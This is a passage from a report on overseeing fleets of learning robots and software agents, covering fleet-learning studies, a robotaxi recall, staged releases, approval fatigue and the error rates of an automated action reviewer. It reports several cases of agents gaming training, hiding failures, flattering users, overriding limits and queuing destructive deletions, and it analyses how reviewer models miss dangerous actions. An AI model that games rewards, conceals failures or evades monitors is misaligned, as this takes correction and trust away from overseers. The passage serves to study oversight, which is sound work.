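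Here θₖ is the set of parameters from machine k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total across all machines.

Averaging can fail badly if the copies have drifted apart. For example, two cars might each run a small network with one internal unit that responds to cones and one that responds to buses. If the cone unit comes first in car A and second in car B, both networks still work, because the order is arbitrary. But averaging them makes each unit respond half to cones and half to buses, so the merged network cannot tell the two apart. Federated learning reduces this problem by starting all the copies from the same parameters and merging often. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, a 2023 paper by Lirui Wang and colleagues, instead matches corresponding units before averaging. In simulation, the method merged policies trained on 50 manipulation tasks into one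 that did well on nearly all of them.

Merging also makes rare lessons easy to lose. If one car in 100 has learned to handle a strange junction and all the cars have the same amount of data, its changes count for 1% of the average. With pooled data, an engineer can find the examples from that junction and train on them more often. The company can also delete a wrong answer and retrain. Mistakes are harder to repair in a merged policy because the effect of a wrong answer is mixed into every parameter.

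Pooling needs far more bandwidth than merging and is less private. In the 96-robot study, a typical recording of one attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes, and the robots made 9,834 attempts in a day, which adds up to roughly 15 terabytes. Pooling puts every customer's data in the same place, which could rule it out for a company whose agents work on several clients' private code. Merging exposes less, although trained parameters can still reveal some of their training data.

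### What recent robot fleets achieved

Three projects in 2026 tested the whole loop on physical robots, and all pooled their data. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, was involved in all three and supplied the robots, so they are closer to one line of work than to three independent confirmations.

In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) used ten two-armed robots to restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The robots started with a policy trained on about 160 hours of data. They then worked for three hours while people stepped in to correct them, and the policy kept training on the results. Its final success rates were 94%, 96% and 98% on the three kinds of task.

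In the paper, corrections improved success far more than ordinary demonstrations did. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised a weaker policy's success rate from 58% to 61%, while three hours of work with corrections raised success from 57% to 80%. Several robots probably worked in parallel during those three hours, so the total robot time was longer, but still far less than 80 hours. The theory behind dataset aggregation predicts this result, since corrections cover the situations that the policy's mistakes create.

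The team also varied the number of robots on the grocery task. After three hours, one robot reached 80.5%, two reached 88.7% and four reached 92.5%. The paper calls the speed-up near-linear, which overstates it. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% and four took 72, so four robots were 2.4 times as fast but used about 65% more robot time.

Wang and colleagues' system, Learning While Deploying (LWD), also learns from failed attempts. It trains a second network to estimate how likely each action is to lead to success, then adjusts the policy towards the actions with higher estimates. Sixteen robots worked on eight tasks for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data. LWD raised the average score to 0.95, from 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations, while a method that mostly copied human corrections reached 0.85.

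That 0.95 combines two kinds of score, so it is not quite a success rate. Each attempt at the four grocery tasks either succeeded or failed, but on the four long tasks, such as making tea, the robot got credit for each step it completed. A robot that completes six of seven steps scores 0.86 even though it hasn't finished the task. The average on the long tasks was 0.91.

In the 96-robot study, researchers tried to remove the need for corrections after the first stage. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of its recording from just before the attempt ended. It then searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the moments most similar in camera images and arm positions. The policy trains more often on what the successful robots did at those moments, and it never copies the failed actions. One robot's failure can therefore lead the policy to train more on a solution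 that another robot found.

This raised average success across five tasks from 81.0% to 97.3%. The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data, so this is the best evidence of the three that a lesson carries over to other machines. On the task that was hardest to scale, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People controlling the same arms remotely succeeded 75% of the time, so a policy can outperform the people who taught it if it learns from results as well as from their movements.

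| Project | Robots | Human work | Did a larger fleet help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOP | 10 | Demonstrations beforehand, then corrections for three hours | Yes, from one robot to four |
| LWD | 16 | About 525 hours of demonstrations and deliberate failures beforehand, then corrections for four hours | Not tested |
| 96-robot study | 16 to 96, depending on the task | Demonstrations and corrections beforehand, then a label and a reset for every attempt | Generally, but some small fleets got worse |

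Neither SOP nor LWD reports how much time people spent on corrections, so readers cannot calculate their return on human effort, the measure Fleet-DAgger introduced. The 96-robot study needed no new expert actions in its final stage, but people still had to label attempts and unpack the boxes between them. If each label and reset took a minute, which is close to the typical gap between attempts, the day's run would have taken about 164 hours of human work, or around 24 people at once, one for every four robots. A real packing line would not need anyone to unpack the boxes, but a person or an automated system would still have to judge whether each one was packed correctly.

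Larger fleets did much better in that study. On phone packing, 16 robots reached 86.7% and 96 reached 98.3%. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had six times as much data. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether 96 robots learn more in an hour than 16 do in six. With eight robots, the final stage made the policy worse on two tasks, perhaps because eight were too few to have found a solution to every type of failure by then.

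Adding robots did not always help in the earlier stage, where people supplied the corrections. Gains levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third. The team suggests that limited human attention may be one reason. If so, this is the same limit on fan-out that affects the rest of the operation.

### When a wrong answer becomes a rule

Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars, and each meets a stopped school bus with hard-to-see signals about once a month, or about 100 encounters a day across the fleet. If the cars ask operators for help each time, and operators are wrong 2% of the time, about two cars a day get a wrong answer. Now suppose the company trains the policy on a batch of answers that wrongly label such buses as inactive. If the cars then stop asking and always drive past, they commit about 100 violations a day, and operators see none of them because the cars send no requests.

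A single wrong label would rarely do this. If the training data contain 40 examples of the situation and one is wrong, the policy will probably follow the other 39. Mistakes with a common cause are more dangerous. If glare on the video hides the lights from every operator, most of the 40 labels may be wrong in the same way, and the policy will learn the error as a reliable pattern. Rare situations are also vulnerable, because one wrong label may be the only example the policy has.

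In Austin in January 2026, an operator mistakenly answered "No" to a question about a school bus's signals, according to NTSB. The log of that exchange would contain a picture of the bus, the question and the wrong answer. Unless someone corrected the answer during labelling, the record would be a training example for driving past a school bus with children on board. Waymo has not disclosed whether it trains on such answers.

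A company can reduce this risk by checking answers against what happened next. For example, a bus that pulls in its stop arms ten seconds later must have had them out. When no such evidence exists, the company can have a second person label a sample of the answers without seeing the first label, giving priority to answers that permit a dangerous action.

### What the training data leave out

An agent-gated fleet collects answers only when an agent asks for help, so its training data overrepresent unusual cases. Suppose cones close the lane at 95% of ordinary roadworks, but at only half of the confusing ones that cars send to operators. A policy trained mainly on these requests could become less certain about closures it used to handle well.

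The random audits of unflagged work can correct for this. If a reviewer checks 50 of 1,000 tasks in which no agent asked for help, each one represents 20 tasks, so training can give it 20 times the weight of a request that the company always records. With these weights, the training data reflects the true mix of easy and hard cases.

The 96-robot method learns from successes, so it can copy only what some robot has already managed to do. If the whole fleet fails at a step, the search returns the nearest successful moment, even if it is a poor match. In that case, a person demonstrating a new technique helps more than many further attempts by the robots.

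### Forgetting old skills

A neural network stores all its skills in the same parameters, so training on new examples can damage abilities those examples don't use. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. For example, a self-driving car trained on new roadworks data could handle roadworks better but become worse at roundabouts, and the roadworks data would not show the decline.

The usual defence is to keep training on old data as well. SOP gives each task an equal share of training, then splits that share between recent work and older demonstrations. The share for recent work is

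share = exp(α × L_new) / (exp(α × L_new) + exp(L_old))

where L_new and L_old are the policy's average errors on the two kinds of data, and α is a number above 1 that favours recent work. Suppose α is 2. If the errors are 0.5 on recent work and 0.2 on old data, recent work gets 69% of the training. When the policy has learned the new material and that error falls to 0.05, the share drops to just under half. The software also keeps the share between 20% and 80%, so neither kind of data ever disappears.

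SOP and LWD also leave large parts of the network unchanged while the robots learn, which protects general abilities such as understanding instructions. These precautions are sensible, but the experiments provide little evidence about forgetting, because the tests in all three projects covered the same tasks as the training. Pan and colleagues list learning new skills without catastrophic forgetting as an open question.

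An update can make a policy worse even at the task it has just practised. In the 96-robot study, training on randomly chosen successful attempts, without the search for relevant moments, lowered the phone-packing score from 79.2% to 64.2%. In LWD's comparison, the method that relied on human corrections lowered the tea-making score from 0.64 to 0.60, though a difference that small could be chance. A company that assumes every update is an improvement will sometimes release a worse agent.

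### Learning to avoid the operator

Some methods learn from when a person intervenes and rely less on what the person does. In RLIF, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent receives a penalty when an intervention begins and no reward or penalty otherwise, so it learns to act in ways that don't lead people to intervene. This is useful because someone who can see that a robot is about to drop a cup may still be clumsy at steering the arm.

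But an agent can avoid interventions in two ways. It can do the job well, or it can make problems harder to notice. The second is easiest when the agent itself decides whether to ask for help. Suppose training subtracts c points for each request and F points for each failure that someone discovers. If the chance of failure without help is q, and the chance that anyone discovers a failure is d, asking pays off only when

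q × d × F > c

Suppose training deducts 1 point when an agent asks for help and 5 points when people discover a failure. If people discover 20% of failures, the expected penalty for not asking is at most 1 point, so the agent never gains by asking, even when it is sure to fail. If audits raise the discovery rate to 60%, the agent should ask whenever its chance of failure is above a third. This kind of training therefore rewards silence less as the company gets better at finding hidden failures.

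Agents may ask for help less often because they have become more competent or because they have only learned to stop asking, and the number of requests alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose agents used to ask for help on 200 of 1,000 tasks and made mistakes on 2% of the other 800, or 16 tasks. After training, they ask on only 50. If they have become more competent, audits of the 950 unaided tasks might still find mistakes in about 2%, even though 150 of them used to need help. If they have only stopped asking, and fail on 40% of those 150, they make 60 more mistakes, for a total of 76, or 8% of the unaided tasks.

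Three other checks would help to tell competence from avoidance:

- Give the new version the tasks on which the old version asked for help, and have experts grade the results.
- Include tasks that nobody could complete without more information, such as a request to email "the client" when there are three. A competent agent still asks.
- Compare the agent's work when it has reason to expect a review with its work when it does not.

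LWD avoids a direct penalty by saving human interventions as ordinary experience and rewarding only the final result. This could create the opposite problem, although the paper does not test for it. If a person rescues a robot and the attempt succeeds, the mistake that required the rescue becomes part of a successful record, and the policy may learn that such mistakes do little harm. Developers could check for both problems by recording the final result separately from the human help it required.

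### A recall that did not end the violations

Waymo's recall of cars that set off too soon after stopping for school buses shows why a fleet-wide fix needs its own evidence. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025. Waymo told the agency that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November, and it filed the formal recall on 10 December. According to NTSB, the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

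Cars in Austin passed stopped school buses again on 12 and 14 January. NHTSA opened its November 2026 query to check whether the update had adequately fixed the defect. The regulator said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is not a finding of fault, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

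The update may have lowered the rate of violations even though most incidents came after it. Suppose cars passed 10 buses illegally in 50,000 encounters before an update and 15 in 300,000 encounters after it. The rate would have fallen from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the real fleet's rates without the number of encounters. The later incidents do show that installing the update on every car did not end the violations.

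One reason may be that the same violation can have several causes. In the incident on 12 January, the car stopped, then set off after an operator gave it a wrong answer. An update that made cars better at waiting for a bus might work as designed and still not cover what a car does when a person tells it there is nothing to wait for.

To be 95% confident that a rare violation now happens in fewer than 1 in 20,000 encounters, a company needs its cars to go through about 60,000 encounters in a row without a violation. It can get a provisional answer sooner by replaying recorded encounters and varying the light, traffic and operator replies in simulation. Finishing the update only proves that the cars have the new software, so the company should keep the problem open until the violation rate has fallen.

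### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release limits how many agents a bad update can affect before anyone notices. The expected number of bad outcomes is

f × N × λ × p × T

where f is the share of the fleet with the update, N is the fleet size, λ is how often each agent meets the situation, p is the chance that the new version gets it wrong, and T is the time until someone stops the release. In the school-bus example, 3,000 cars that each meet such a bus once a month and always get it wrong cause 700 violations in a week. If only 30 cars have the update, they cause seven.

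A staged release cannot reliably catch faults that appear only in rare situations. Those 30 cars meet only one such bus a day, so if the new version gets 10% of them wrong, a week-long trial has about a 50% chance of showing no violation. A small first stage is good at catching common faults, such as cars that brake too hard or request help twice as often. The company needs to test rare and serious situations before the release.

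Each past correction can become a regression test, a saved case that the new version must still handle correctly. Each test should include a few variations so that the policy cannot pass by memorising the original. The set should also include cases where the right response is to ask for help. Waymo says in its letter that every software release cycle includes checks that its cars work as designed, including that they refuse unsafe path suggestions from operators.

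An overall score can hide serious new failures. Suppose the old version passes 990 of 1,000 saved cases and the new one passes 992. The new version may have fixed all ten old failures but failed eight cases that the old version passed. If one of those eight involves a school bus, the higher score doesn't justify releasing the new version.

The three projects ran their learning robot fleets very differently. SOP sent out new parameters every 25 training steps and LWD every 50. Their published procedures include no test between training and release, which is reasonable in a laboratory where the worst result is a spilled drink. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not explicitly account for safety. Faster updates did not always improve learning. On phone packing with 16 robots, the 96-robot project's method reached 86.7% with updates every 500 steps but 75.0% with updates every 100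 steps, which was worse than before the training.

For each action, a version record should show which policy the agent was running, what data had trained it and which instructions it had. Without this, a company cannot tell which update caused a problem. The robot projects found that even small mismatches matter. SOP's robots change policy only between attempts, so that no recording mixes two versions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes how, after a crash, a command meant for a robot's old control process could end up in the new one's recording. The policy would then train on actions that did not match what the robot had seen, and no error message would appear. The system therefore tags every message with the process it belongs to and discards any that do not match.

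Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, should be quick, and a company should practise it, but it does not undo harm already done. It also leaves the bad data in place, so if wrong labels caused the fault, the next round of training will bring the fault back unless someone removes those labels.

Sometimes the agents cannot receive the earlier version. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many could no longer start up, so a person had to repair them. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages but not this file, which it treated as routine content. Any file that changes how a whole fleet behaves needs the same precautions as the software.

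### Corrections that train software agents

Software companies already run this loop on their users' reactions. The code editor Cursor suggests edits as a programmer types, and in 2025 its developers described how they train the suggestion model on whether people accept them. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth showing when

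0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 25%. The model learns when to stay quiet as well as what to suggest. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28% more often.

Acceptance is a convenient training label, but it does not show whether the code was right. If a tired reviewer approves 100 changes without reading them and five are faulty, the agent trains on five faulty changes labeled as good. Approval fatigue can therefore harm the agent as well as the project. It helps to delay labeling until the company can check whether the code passed later tests or was rewritten within a week. The company could also give less weight to approvals that took two seconds.

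Cursor later trained its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way, and the company described two ways the agent learned to avoid penalties. At first, the training data left out attempts with an invalid command, so the agent learned to send broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers changed the rewards to stop both habits. The second habit shows a risk in training agents to ask more questions, since they can learn to ask instead of working if asking carries no penalty.

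OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how user feedback can mislead a company. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

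Before the full release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The user trial could not have exposed the problem, because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. A staged release needs at least one measure that the agent was not trained to improve, such as expert review of a random sample.

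Many corrections to software agents don't change the model's parameters. A team can write "run the payment tests before every release" in an instruction file that each coding agent reads at the start of a session. Some agents also save notes to a memory that others can read. Either method can spread a correction to hundreds of agents almost immediately, and because it involves no training, it cannot cause catastrophic forgetting. Anyone can read the instruction, see who added it and delete it.

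But a written correction can still spread a mistake. Suppose an engineer tells one agent to skip the payment tests because the test server is down for the afternoon. The agent saves "skip the payment tests" to the shared memory. The next day the server is working again, but 200 agents skip the tests without asking, because none of them is in doubt. The engineer's answer was correct, but the agent caused the error by saving it without the reason or the time limit.

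A shared note should record who wrote it, which projects it covers, why it exists and when it expires. An agent should be able to propose a note for the whole fleet but not publish one. Otherwise, one agent's misunderstanding, or an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page, can reach every other agent.

The company can test a new instruction much as it would test a new model, by running the same 100 saved tasks with and without it. It should also retest old instructions from time to time. As the file grows, instructions start to conflict, and an agent may follow the wrong one or overlook both. If an instruction no longer changes any result, the team can probably delete it, unless it guards against something too rare for the tests to include.

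## What changes when the agents are software

Robotaxi companies keep most of their figures on human supervision confidential. Companies that sell coding agents have published more, and their figures suggest that people check much less than the number of permission screens implies.

### What people do with permission requests

In its original default mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That could be reasonable, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, so they do object when they have something to think about. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

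Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

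This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than a researcher's assumed curve. It also suggests that fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands when they had just started. The true miss rates may be lower, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic replacement. Neither fact easily explains why testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, although those who worked through more requests may have differed from the others.

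People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. After 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or someone stops it.)

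Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble, which is a move towards human-gated supervision. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad actions went uninterrupted. Human gating also scales badly, so it may work with one coding agent but fail with ten.

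### How many agents people run

Most people do not run a fleet yet. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied a week's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point. These figures are based on each person's peak for the week, and an overlap of 30 seconds was enough to count, so the number of agents people usually run at once is lower.

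Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents. Eight typically ran three agents. The most anyone had run on their own screens was eight, though one developer also sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. Several described finding an agent waiting for an answer to a question they had never seen. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, reports a similar personal limit of three or four agents and warns that people who exceed theirs may accept work without reading it.

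Long and colleagues then built a tool that detects tasks that would edit the same file, logs what each agent has done, and shows all the agents on one screen, where an agent that needs an answer blinks yellow. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and ran about one more agent at their peak. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong.

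The study had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in control. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people can know an agent has finished without knowing whether its work is right. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

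### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the researchers estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been.

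The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, but human review changed much more. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

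The number of pull requests with no human review grew by a larger factor than their share did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 earlier ones, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

Reverts are an incomplete measure of the errors that got through, because someone has to notice a faulty change before reverting it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and the company finds and reverts half of those, so it reverts 2% of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 8%, but people read less closely and find only a quarter of the faulty changes, the revert rate is still 2%.

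Engineers also often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, especially when other code already depends on it. He and colleagues looked for such fixes and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same code. Other problems, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited or code that the team no longer understands, may not lead to a revert for months, if ever. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out problems that emerge more slowly.

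Public projects show less review too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from "fleet operators". In early 2024, before agents were in use, people reviewed only about 50% of pull requests in that same category, so AI cannot explain the whole gap.

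### Where the comparison with robots holds and fails

A software agent can complete an action in milliseconds. Someone who sees a robot arm drifting towards a cup can take the controls, but nobody can take over a delete command halfway through. The robotics research on takeovers therefore does not apply to single actions, although a person can still redirect a job that lasts an hour. This strengthens the lesson that agents should ask before they act. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check blocked the commands before they ran.

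A Waymo operator usually answers within seconds, but judging a software agent's finished work can take longer than producing it. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, a person needs at least three and a half minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute. Agents also spend time on tests and searches, which gives the reviewer a chance to catch up. If an agent works for 20 minutes and the result takes ten to review, the fan-out formula gives 20 / 10 + 1 = 3 agents, even with no allowance for waiting. Human time therefore limits the size of a software fleet even more than a robot fleet, and Waymo's 43 cars per operator is almost useless as a guide to staffing.

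Software tasks also vary more than the questions a remote taxi operator answers, so their operators are less interchangeable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When the person seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% when they seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Claude judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so these numbers are rough. They weaken the case for a single pool of operators, but smaller pools could still work, because most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject rather than deep expertise.

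The robots in a fleet work on separate tasks, but coding agents often change the same program. If one agent designs a database and three others write code that uses it, a supervisor's wrong answer to the first agent spoils all four pieces of work. Pausing the first agent may stall the other three. Rules that score each request by itself are therefore less reliable, as are queue calculations that assume requests are independent. A company can make the agents' work much more independent by dividing it well. Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed split tasks so that agents would not touch each other's code. One of them found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

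A person can recognise a traffic cone as well as any car can, but a coding agent may have read hundreds of files that its supervisor has never opened. Dataset aggregation assumes that the human's answer is the better one, so its lesson is weaker for technical questions but still holds for questions about what the person wants. Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) and to ask for passwords or other access (12%). A supervisor can answer many such questions without reading the code, but needs tests or another expert to find out whether the code works.

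Harm from software can also stay hidden for weeks, whereas people notice a stalled robotaxi immediately. Suppose 200 agents each complete two changes a day, and 30 days pass before anyone discovers that they have been storing customer data insecurely. By then, they have made 12,000 changes. Staged release protects less well against hidden harm, because a short trial can end before the harm appears. Random audits become more valuable because they can find a flaw before it causes visible trouble.

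Software agents are easy to copy and pause, which strengthens the robot lessons about testing and load shedding. A company can run the old and new versions of an agent on the same 1,000 saved tasks overnight, whereas a robotaxi company can't exactly repeat traffic conditions on real streets. But paused agents still tie up some resources. According to *Held While Waiting* (2026), 1,000 agent sessions running at once kept only 1.6 to 15 processor cores busy, but held 1,000 computing environments and 1,000 places in the provider's quota. If paused agents fill the quota, urgent work cannot start, even though the computers look idle.

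Software agents are easy to copy, so a fleet can also grow within minutes beyond what its operators can supervise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes scripted workflows that can start up to 1,000 agents in a single run, with 16 working at once by default.

### Software as the first reviewer

Anthropic's response to hasty approvals was to have software check the agent's actions first. It calls this auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

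1. A fixed list lets through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. Edits inside the project folder also go through, because people can review them later.
2. For everything else, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If it decides to block, the model considers the same action again, this time with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls in the user.

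The company published error rates for the quick decision alone and for the whole process.

| Test | Quick decision only | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At these rates the reviewer blocks about 83 dangerous actions and 400 safe ones, so roughly five blocks in six are mistakes. Sending every block to a person would waste a lot of time, but a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.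 The reviewer also checks agents that would never have reported a problem.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly given permission to overwrite the project's history.

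The rate also depends heavily on the test. In the study with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of a stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Some of those actions never reached the model because the fixed rules let them through. A company should therefore test a reviewer on the company's own work, including vague instructions like those its staff write.

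Even a person and a model can make the same mistakes. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of these. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's. Some commands were apparently hard for both, so using these testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

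Two similar models may share more errors than a person and a model do, because they learned from much of the same material. If an agent wrongly identifies a database as test-only, a reviewer built on a related model may make the same mistake from the same clues. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that identical agents with identical evidence "manufacture confidence, not corroboration". Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents.

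Anthropic removes one cause of shared errors between the agent and the reviewer model by hiding the agent's explanations, which could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer did worse when it could read them. But hiding the explanations doesn't help with gaps that both models have from training, and the published miss rates don't measure those gaps separately. A company could give the same known mistakes to reviewer models from different developers and count how many they all miss. Ordinary tests and fixed database limits avoid the problem of shared training gaps.

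### Four views of what people should oversee

A strong argument for requiring a person to approve individual risky actions is that the moment before an irreversible action is the last chance to prevent the harm. People may also approve requests hastily partly because agents ask about nearly everything. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If agents asked only about those, a person would see eight requests per 1,000 actions and could spend several minutes on each.

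Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval of every action, because they could slow people down without making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its own data support it. The objection does not apply to a rule limited to irreversible actions, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the narrower rule still depends on people reading the eight requests, and most of the testers missed a clearly dangerous command even early in a session.

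A second view is that a company should **widen an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable**. Zhu and Cai would give an agent more power only where evidence shows that people can trace its actions, limit its authority, detect failures and recover from them. This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a check. It also lets a company start with reversible work and stop using people's time on checks that find nothing. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

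The difficulty is deciding what counts as proof that an agent can be trusted. Zhu and Cai attribute results to a whole system, which includes the model, the software around it, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the work. Good results on a test database therefore don't establish that an agent can be trusted on the live one, and a new model version requires new evidence. This approach works best for frequent tasks whose results a company can check soon afterwards.

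Mitchell and colleagues want developers to **design agents around what a person can understand**. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as automation takes over more of the work, operators lose practice and lose track of the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Approving agents' actions and widening their autonomy both depend on a competent person, and long use of agents may erode that competence.

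Their remedies include pauses at important decisions, displays that help people regain their understanding, and regular work that uses their skills. These would slow agents down, and there is still limited direct evidence that supervising agents erodes expertise. But Long and colleagues' experiment supports part of the case, since a better overview raised output without significantly increasing people's sense of control. Developers also do much of their oversight before an agent acts, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that it begins when they configure the agent and plan the task. A readable plan may therefore help them more than a clearer approval button.

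The fourth view is that **a human in the loop cannot make delegated work safe**. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people who use agents delegate judgement as well as labour. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions. It can go wrong at either step and still produce a result that looks correct. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

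In their account, a person can intervene usefully only if they understand the system well enough, can see clearly what it is doing and have real control over it. For example, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. More reliable agents can make useful intervention harder, because people become complacent and the remaining failures are less obvious. If the company still names the user as the safeguard, the user takes the blame for failures that the developer or employer could have prevented.

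Passi and Singh write that human oversight will always be necessary. They want developers to make agents' work easier to inspect, and employers to give supervisors time, authority and access to records, with independent reviews after failures. Their argument is strongest where nobody can judge the result without knowing how the agent reached it. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a correct result is not enough unless the method was sound. The method matters much less in a task with a quick and complete test, such as sorting a list.

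### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
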